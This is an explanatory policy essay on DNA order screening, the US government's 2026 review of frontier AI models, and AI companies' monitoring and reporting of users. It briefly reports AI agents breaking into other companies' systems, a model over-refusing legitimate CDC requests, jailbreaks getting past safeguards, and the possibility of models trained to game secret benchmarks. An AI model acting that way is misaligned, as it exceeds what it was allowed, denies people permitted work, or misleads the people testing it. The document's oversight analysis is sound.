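Screening DNA orders raises a privacy problem even when every customer is honest, because a drug firm won't want outsiders to see a sequence that may be its most valuable secret. The screening database is also sensitive, since a full list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker.

SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation, uses cryptography to keep both secret. One of its designers is Ronald Rivest, whose research the NSA had offered to fund in 1980. The method relies on the same kind of arithmetic as the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. A toy version, again dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder, works like this:

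1. The supplier's software turns a piece of the order into a number, say 8. It disguises the number by raising it to a random secret power, say 3, which leaves a remainder of 6. It sends only the 6.
2. Separate computers called key servers hold a secret power of their own, say 5. They raise 6 to that power and send back the remainder, 2.
3. The supplier removes its disguise by raising 2 to the fourth power, which cancels out the earlier 3. The remainder is 16, the same as if the key servers had worked directly on the 8.
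4. The database stores every dangerous piece in the same protected form. If the list includes the piece numbered 8, it contains a 16, and the supplier learns that there is a match.

The key servers receive only the 6, which reveals nothing useful because the supplier chooses a new disguise each time. The database receives the 16 but not the sequence behind it, and the supplier never sees the list. The real system uses enormous numbers and splits the secret power between several servers, so that no single operator can work out what customers are ordering by testing guesses.

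This greatly reduces what honest customers disclose, but they still need to trust others. The supplier knows what it is making and for whom. A customer whose order matches the list loses most of the protection, since the supplier has to ask questions and may have to report the answers. Because the list is secret, customers cannot check that it contains only dangerous sequences. An operator could in principle add a harmless sequence to find out who works on it, so an independent body should be able to inspect the list.

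### From voluntary guidance to the 2026 policy

The American government first issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. In April 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a stronger version, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

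But suppliers could vouch for their own compliance. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that this had left dangerous gaps and called for outside audits and tests.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It required agencies to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's official page on the old rules, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that a new version would follow. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. Until then, suppliers did not know what the government would require.

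NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* compares the new policy with the old one. The main changes concern verification and reporting:

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases it covers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Recipients of federal life-science funding |
| Evidence that a supplier screens properly | Mostly the supplier's own statement | Tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
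| Reports to the authorities | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screening services report flagged orders directly, and suppliers report unresolved concerns |
| Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |

Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will therefore have good reason to watch what their scientists buy.

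The direct reports matter most for privacy. If "flagged" means any match with the database, the FBI will receive the names of many vaccine researchers before anyone has asked them a question. If it means a match that remains suspicious after a check, the FBI should receive few names. NIST will set the procedures, and the choice deserves more attention than it has received. Eight years of records could help investigators trace a weapon after an attack, but they would also reveal a lot about unpublished research to the government or a thief.

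The same executive order produced a separate policy on experiments. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the White House restricted "dangerous gain-of-function" research and some international work on 28 July 2026. Earlier oversight applied to a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new rules depend on the possible consequences of the work. They can cover unlisted dangers, but they make it harder for scientists to know in advance whether an experiment is allowed.

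### Private buyers, new bills and rules abroad

The screening policy does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. This is an odd gap for a counterproliferation measure, since terrorists are unlikely to have federal funding. Suppliers that also sell to federally funded customers may well screen everyone, but they are not required to.

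Two bills would go further. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House bill is H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants sponsors to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. California has considered a similar state law, though Gammack would prefer a single national rule.

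Major American suppliers support federal legislation. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* points out that it would favor firms that already meet the standards. The industry's support is therefore slightly suspect, because costly rules can also keep out small competitors. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists this kind of industry influence over regulators among the risks but still recommends enforceable requirements. The companies' complaint about unfair competition is still convincing, since careful suppliers do lose sales to careless ones.

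Britain has so far asked suppliers to screen orders and customers, in guidance issued in October 2024, but has not required them to. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make such checks mandatory in the European Union. Hopkins expects American rules to spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

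Even a law that covered every supplier would not make screening reliable indefinitely. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that AI and new laboratory methods are already weakening current checks. They work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit funder that supports screening, which makes this admission somewhat more credible. Their goals for 2030 include having more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and keeping enough secret that an attacker cannot tell which suppliers might let an order through. That secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge the system.

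Sentinel Bio also wants to extend monitoring to contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens, and to find ways to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement. AI companies have begun to look for similar signs among their users. Combining reports from several suppliers might reveal a weapons project that no single company could detect. British analysts pieced together Khan's orders in a similar way, but they started from a network they already suspected. A system that collected flags on every customer would give the FBI a growing file on biologists, and cryptographic screening would do little to protect them because each report would name the customer.

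## Government review of frontier AI models

Even the developers of a frontier AI model learn much of what it can do by testing it. Reviewers have no equivalent of the list of dangerous sequences that a DNA supplier can compare with an order. Security agencies became involved because they hold secret knowledge about some of the abilities worth checking, such as designing a weapon or breaking into a protected network.

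Until 2026, civilian institutes led this testing and companies took part voluntarily. On 2 June 2026 an executive order gave the NSA's director the job of deciding which models have dangerous hacking abilities. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreigners from two models made by Anthropic, a leading American AI company. The department withdrew the ban after 18 days, but AI companies now know it could issue another.

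### Testing before 2026

Britain launched an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the US Commerce Department soon set up a body with the same name. Both governments have since renamed them. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

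In 2024 CAISI's parent agency, NIST, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out other leading companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Testers who want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon usually try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. They might give the same laboratory problem to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only internet search. A model that only repeats what is in a textbook gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

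A model's answers about nuclear weapons are difficult to mark because the correct ones may be restricted data. Most of a company's staff are not legally allowed to see that information, so they can't tell a real design secret from a plausible mistake. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American warheads, began testing Anthropic's models. Experts with clearances can mark the answers in a classified setting and tell the company how serious the risk is without revealing which answers were right.

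Under these arrangements the agencies contributed expertise and the company decided whether to release the model.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 after postponing it in May. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the final draft specified a role for NIST's director that an earlier draft had not mentioned. But NIST only helps to design the system. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with five parts:

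1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", along with a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model exceeds the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". The director must consult CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, but does not need their agreement.
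3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of such models.

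The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Trusted partners get the model first because a model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. A bank with early access can fix its flaws before criminals can use the model to find them.

The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or government approval for new models. This limits the agencies' powers under the order, but not under other laws. Another clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot use the order to sue.

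A threshold is not fully objective, because whether a model crosses it depends partly on how testers set up the test. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt. If testers allow one attempt, it will probably fail. If they allow 20 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The tools testers give the model can matter just as much. Attackers can often retry easily, which is a reason to allow many attempts, but doing so would also put weaker models over the threshold. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot see which choice the agencies made.

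### From hacking to mass casualties

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, which is a large gap for an effort to prevent mass casualties. A model that could guide an amateur through growing anthrax would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking.

Cyberattacks have so far caused much more disruption than death. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to roughly 230,000 people in Ukraine, but only for a few hours. In 2017 malicious software forced British hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The most worrying attack that year was on a Saudi petrochemical plant, where intruders got into the emergency shutdown equipment. They apparently made a mistake, and the plant shut down safely.

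A successful attack of that kind could be much worse. In 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and an attacker might be able to cause a similar leak. But besides finding a software flaw, the attacker would have to understand the particular plant's equipment and defeat physical safeguards, such as relief valves, that no computer controls. A long blackout could also kill many people by stopping water pumps, heating and hospital machines, though engineers would be working to restore power the whole time.

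The threat is therefore real but less direct than a contagious pathogen. The agencies probably began with hacking because models were already good at it and the NSA knows the subject well. Hacking could also add to the older threats. Khan had to take a job to get centrifuge designs, but a capable model might help someone steal such designs from a company's computers.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

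On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. An "is informed" letter like this one lets officials impose a licence requirement on one company without first publishing a general rule. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), described the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, as unprecedented.

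The letter cited two legal powers, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an export rule aimed at foreign military intelligence.

American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The order therefore covered foreign nationals in the United States, including some Anthropic employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

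The government cited national security. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, wrote that the order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The White House was reportedly worried that China could gain access to Mythos 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its own AI models, so its motives are hard to judge from outside.

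In December 2025 the British institute reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had examined, so a jailbreak alone would not have set these models apart. The danger of a jailbreak depends on what the model can do without its safeguards, and the public has only the government's claim that the danger here was exceptional.

Before the end of June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. On 30 June it withdrew all the controls, after reviewing what Lutnick called the "diversion risks", that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

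According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. "Alignment" here could mean stronger safeguards or a more cooperative company.

If the danger was as serious as officials believed, losing two products for 18 days was a minor harm. But the order, meant to keep a few hostile users away from the models, led Anthropic to cut off all its customers, nearly all of whom were harmless.

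OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 through a limited preview, and the government reviewed its later model, GPT-6 Astra. A limited preview resembles the order's system of trusted partners because both give a few organisations access to a model before everyone else.

### The framework, the accord and the task force

The agencies finalised the voluntary framework in August. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy was inevitable because the benchmark is classified. But the framework is supposed to set out how a company submits a model and what protection it gets in return, and officials could surely publish most of that without helping a hacker.

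Public concern then shifted from what people might do with a model to what a model might do by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business.

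The signatories of the White House accord promised to work with independent auditors, who would check that AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their tools from hacking "technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord is voluntary and appears to have no legal force.

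On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its three vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the head of the government's personnel office. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the announcements that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

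The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period that ends on 12 February 2027. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. The June benchmark did not cover biosecurity, so the report could lead to a broader review.

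The task force also plans a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The White House account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules (NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*), but the charter reportedly raises the possibility of a legal duty to report such incidents (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

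On 3 December officials met the six companies again and agreed on deadlines. The dates come from a White House statement summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls in "critical areas" |
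| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The critical areas include cyber and biological security, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, but IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reported that they had not yet been fully defined. The auditors are due to be in place a month before the standards, without a complete list of what to check. The accord has been described as nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline probably faces little more than embarrassment.

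At the same meeting, officials repeated their view that recent discoveries by AI companies did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to current encryption. Officials were much more alarmed by such discoveries in the late 1970s, when the government tried to restrict academic work on codes.

### Licensing without a statute

Licensing normally requires a company to get the government's permission before it sells something. The June order expressly rules out such a requirement, but critics think the government has created something close to it.

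Their first argument is that developers cannot opt out of the label. The NSA can assess a model without the developer's consent, and the order requires it to share the results only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn that its model is on the list. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all."

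He is right about the label, but it has no automatic legal effect under the order, and a company may release a covered model whenever it likes. The argument is much stronger when the export order is also considered. Officials don't have to state a threat, because a company that refuses the 30-day review knows that the Commerce Department can send a letter cutting off its foreign customers, and perhaps its American ones too if the company can't tell them apart.

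No public evidence shows that the reviewing agencies have punished a company for refusing a review. Customers were already using both models by the time of the 12 June letter, so the letter did not require approval before release. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the order.

EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" under a transparent and fair process set by statute. Large companies, including large DNA suppliers, have some interest in rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet, but companies rarely ask for a law that would let the government block their products.

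A statute could define the threshold in general terms, set a deadline for decisions, require officials to give the company their reasons, and provide an appeal. American export law exempts most decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, which leaves a company mainly with constitutional claims. Judges can handle classified evidence, as the FISA Court does every week, and in a dispute over a model the company could be present to argue its side.

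The main objection is that Congress is slow, so a threshold written into law in 2026 might be useless a year later. Congress could avoid this problem by writing the procedure into law and letting officials update the tests. Trump has also argued that regulation would hinder the United States in its competition with China. At the time of the June order, proposals before Congress included a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before release and a discussion draft on security testing. Neither offers a quick solution, and bills that have not passed will lapse in early January.

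### The case for secret expertise

National security agencies know which flaws in military and industrial systems remain unfixed, and what foreign hackers can already do without AI. Without this knowledge, a company could easily overestimate or underestimate the danger its model poses. There are also good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a published benchmark could give attackers ideas, and developers could train a model to do well or badly on it.

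These are strong arguments for having agencies test models, but weaker ones for letting an agency make the final decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted the choice of the NSA's director over a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA could run the tests and send its findings to an official whose responsibilities also include the economy and civil liberties.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American networks but breaks into foreign ones, so it would like to have a model that finds unknown software flaws. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. An agency that wants to use a model might be too lenient about its release, or might want to delay other people's access. The order requires "appropriate" restrictions on how the government uses models that companies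 hand over for review, but it leaves the agencies to define them.

The case of Iraq's aluminium tubes shows that secret expertise is useful only if the right experts are heard. The June order requires the NSA's director to consult several officials but, unlike the process for a National Intelligence Estimate, doesn't provide for recording their objections. It also doesn't name the Department of Energy, although a review of cyber capabilities needs nuclear scientists less than a review of weapons knowledge would.

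### Gaps in voluntary review

According to the Congressional Research Service, the June process could miss a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Foreign developers are the most obvious group that might decline. If one of them publishes a model's weights, the NSA can download and test them, but only once they are available to everyone.

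CAISI would struggle to fill these gaps. It receives $10 million a year, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April it hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. By August the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports, and Congress was asking why. Two former officials told AP anonymously in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that the White House could soften its findings.

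The accord relies on auditors the companies hire. AP points out that companies can limit what outside evaluators see and stop using them. The government's new policy on DNA suppliers relies on NIST tests instead, and officials have not explained why AI companies deserve more trust.

Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, said in October that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, and suggested that officials could verify what auditors report to company boards (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The December commitments do not yet include such checks. Kupor also warned that slowing American companies down would not stop their foreign rivals.

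One advantage of voluntary review is that companies may show the government unfinished models and admit problems they would hide from a regulator. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers around 1980 worked partly for this reason. But those researchers had little money at stake, whereas an AI company that submits a model may lose weeks of sales to a competitor that doesn't.

### Room for favouritism

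Officials who decide in secret can favour one company over another without anyone noticing. They help to choose the trusted partners, who get a powerful model early and may gain a commercial advantage as well as better security. In June they also approved which American organisations could use Mythos 5 while everyone else waited.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, so some people wondered whether the export order was a punishment. There is no public proof that it was. The reported jailbreak is a plausible reason for the order, and the government withdrew it fairly quickly. But officials have published too little to rebut the suspicion. Secrecy can protect a dishonest agency, but it also prevents an honest one from showing that it acted properly.

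Tech Policy Press (2026) criticised the order for gaps in transparency and accountability, including the classified benchmark. Publishing the tests would defeat some of their purpose, but the NSA could more safely publish how many models it has assessed and designated, and how long it took, much as the Department of Energy must announce when it classifies private nuclear research. Congress's intelligence committees could check the individual decisions for signs that similar models from different companies were treated differently.

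### The British arrangement

The British AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Many of its researchers came from universities and AI companies. It gets secret knowledge from the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to GCHQ, and from the defence scientists at Porton Down, who know about chemical and biological weapons. The institute runs the tests itself and publishes many of the results.

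| | United States, since June 2026 | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The NSA's director designates models, and the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force | A civilian institute |
| Role of intelligence agencies | Testing and deciding | Advice and expertise |
| Published findings | CAISSI had stopped publishing by August | Many test results |
| Annual budget of the civilian tester | $10 million | About $80 million, going by AP's comparison |
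| Power to demand a model before release | None under the June order | None |

The British system has better safeguards against favouritism, because other researchers can criticise its published tests and the institute isn't responsible for hacking foreign networks. It is also better suited to assessing the risks of mass-casualty weapons, because the institute has studied chemical and biological risks from the start.

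But the institute depends on the companies' goodwill as much as the American agencies do. Most of the leading developers are American, so it can hardly risk offending them, and the British government also wants their investment. A company could ignore a bad result and release its model anyway. The institute's good reputation comes partly from having an easier job, since it has never had to make a decision like the one of 12 June.

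Until 2026, the United States had a broadly similar arrangement, in which a civilian centre could call on the weapons laboratories. The country could return to that arrangement and still use the NSA's knowledge if CAISSI combined the agencies' findings and published a version without the secrets. CAISSI would need a much larger budget and a permanent director to do this.

### Models and their users

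Officials need information from only one company to test a model before release. They enter their own questions and study the answers, and if the model has no customers yet, they cannot read any customer conversations. This makes the 30-day review one of the least intrusive methods security agencies use against mass-casualty threats. It affects perhaps a dozen firms, whereas bulk collection of phone records affected hundreds of millions of people.

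Reviewers may ask firms about a model's design, its training data and any weaknesses they have found. The Congressional Research Service warns that hackers may target the government systems that store the answers. The risk is greatest if the agencies receive a copy of the weights. The order refers only to "access", which officials could also get by using the model on the company's own computers. That would be safer, though testers sometimes need the weights to find out what a model can do without its safeguards.

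The order gives the government no right to see what a company's users type. Agencies that want this information need other legal powers, such as a warrant or, for some foreigners abroad, Section 702. But the separation between models and users is less complete in practice than on paper:

- Training data can include conversations with earlier models, depending on the company's policies and its users' choices.
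- A report of a jailbreak may contain the prompts that caused it and the name of the account. If the task force sets up its warning system without strict limits, the government could receive information about users who were only curious, or who were researchers looking for flaws.
- Export controls encourage companies to identify their users. Anthropic had to shut out everyone in June because it did not know who was foreign. A company that wants to avoid this next time could ask every customer for a passport.

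The passport check would probably affect the most people. It would create records linking millions of named individuals to the questions they ask an AI model, even though the government's original concern was the model itself. Rules for the review could reduce these risks by requiring companies to remove names from incident reports unless there is specific evidence of a crime, and forbidding agencies to use test access to look up individuals.

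Testing a model also can't show who will misuse it. A model that passes in June may help a poisoner in December, after someone finds a new way around its safeguards. Only the company, which can see the conversations, can notice such misuse as it happens.

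## Monitoring AI users, and using AI for surveillance

A company that monitors its AI model for misuse also sees the questions of millions of people who are curious, worried or writing a thriller. National security agencies want to use the companies' models for their own work, which may include searching data on the public. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans.

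### How a company finds a dangerous request

Large AI companies generally look for weapons-related requests in four steps:

1. A classifier, which is a program trained to recognise harmful conversations, gives each conversation a score. If the score is high enough, the system can block the answer or flag the conversation.
2. Employees read flagged conversations and decide whether the user seems dangerous. They may also look at the account's earlier activity.
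3. If the user has broken the company's rules, they can close the account.
4. In the most serious cases, they tell the police or another authority.

If one chat in a million came from someone making a weapon, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. Human reviewers should dismiss most of these at the second step, but they have to read a stranger's conversation to do so, and the user will probably never find out.

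### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the NNSA had used its earlier tests of Claude to draw up a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous.

The NNSA still could not share nuclear secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they tested the classifier within these limits. The company generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some innocent, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores were right, and Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and tried again. The agency could therefore help without reading anyone's conversations.

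FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was 96% accurate on more than 300 prompts. That is about 12 mistakes in 300, but the figure doesn't distinguish missed threats from false alarms. The test was also too small to show that false alarms would be rare. If 150 of the prompts were innocent and the classifier flagged none of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 in 150, or 2%, by a common statistical rule of thumb. That would be far too high for a service with millions of users.

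Real questions may also be harder to judge than invented ones. A student asking how centrifuges work and a buyer for a secret programme might use the same words. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says that early data suggested the classifier worked well on real conversations, which is encouraging but is the company's own assessment.

### Suspected biological weapons research

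Biology is harder to screen because much of the dangerous knowledge also has medical uses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The biological cases involved bird flu, orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox), and venoms and toxins, according to Fox Business's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

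Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him but has a more cautious headline. WDBO reported that Anthropic accepted that some of the research could lead to better vaccines and treatments. Weber's experience gives the warning some weight, but outsiders can't read the conversations, so they can't judge how many of these users were working on weapons.

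The cases involved older models, apart from one attempt to copy a newer model's abilities. Anthropic says models such as Claude Opus 4 were too weak to help skilled users much with dangerous biology, so it designed their safeguards mainly to stop novices. If that is right, the immediate harm was probably small. But the users were apparently experts, whom the safeguards were not mainly designed to stop.

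The company's newer models refuse a wide range of dual-use biological questions, according to KEYT. This will stop some dangerous users and frustrate many legitimate ones. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A university laboratory with the same problem might wait longer for a fix.

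Anthropic argues that AI companies will see threats that governments cannot. In one case it found an Iran-linked user analysing public data to recommend targets among American naval forces, closed the account, and shared what it had learned with government authorities. The company's terms of service were enough to let it look through the user's conversations, which an agency would need legal authority to do.

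### When to tell the police

The best-known dispute over reporting a user involved guns, not a mass-casualty technology. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its automated system flagged conversations describing gun violence.

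OpenAI staff considered telling the police about the shooter's account but decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). To do so, the company required an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm, according to The Gentle Light's *OpenAI says it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025*, which summarizes CBC's coverage. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* reports that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and that some wanted to alert the police. Edelson is a law firm that sues technology companies, but it was relaying the *Wall Street Journal*.

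paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the shooter's second account only after the police named her. Closing an account without telling anyone else warns the suspect and may end the company's view of what the suspect does next, much like an early arrest in a smuggling network.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the Tumbler Ridge shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, and the province's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (DW). The company has since said it would refer the same account to the police if it found it today (*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*).

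Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The RCMP said that officers had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns and later returned them. A report from OpenAI might have changed how police saw the case, or they might have added it to the file without acting on it.

A lower threshold would also have drawbacks. Police would receive more reports about novelists, teenagers with violent fantasies and people in distress, and a visit from armed officers can itself cause harm. Users who feared being reported might stop confiding in a chatbot, or switch to a model on their own computer, where no company can see what they type. A fair judgment of OpenAI's decision would require knowing how many similar accounts it closed that year belonged to people who hurt nobody.

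But requiring imminence looks wrong for mass-casualty weapons. Someone trying to grow a pathogen might be months from success, and by the time the danger is imminent the police may be too late. A company could instead report threats that are credible, specific and very serious, even if the user is at an early stage.

### What American law compels, allows and forbids

In the United States, the main law on such disclosures is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. If it applies to a chatbot, the government usually needs the following:

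| What the government wants | What it usually needs |
|---|---|
| A user's name and payment details | A subpoena, which often involves no judge |
| Other records, such as detailed login history | A court order based on specific facts |
| The conversations, for a criminal case | A search warrant, based on probable cause |
| The conversations of a foreigner abroad, for intelligence | A Section 702 order to the company, with no individual warrant |

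The Act generally forbids a company from volunteering a customer's conversations to the government. The most important exception allows disclosure in an emergency, when the company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires it to act without delay. OpenAI's old threshold resembles this exception, so legal caution may partly explain the threshold. A company may also disclose conversations with the user's consent, or where necessary to protect its own rights or property.

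No general federal law requires a company to report a user who asks about weapons or threatens violence. The closest comparison is child sexual abuse material, which online services must report when they become aware of it, although the law does not require them to look for it.

It is uncertain how well the Act fits chatbots, because Congress wrote it for email and for businesses that rented remote computers. Unlike an email, a chatbot conversation has no human recipient. The Act's protection for data held by a remote computing service depends partly on whether the company may use that data for other purposes, and some AI companies train new models on their users' chats. If a court decided that the Act didn't apply, the main limits on what a company could volunteer would be its privacy policy and any state law.

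### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery firm opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents did not need a warrant to look at what the employees had already seen, though they would generally have needed one to search further.

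This rule is awkward to apply when a machine does the first search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known images of child abuse, but no employee had opened the files. A police officer then viewed them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that he had gone beyond Google's search and violated the Fourth Amendment. Other appeals courts have allowed similar searches. In states under the Ninth Circuit, an agent who receives a chat may need a warrant to read it if only a classifier has examined it, but probably not if an employee has already read it.

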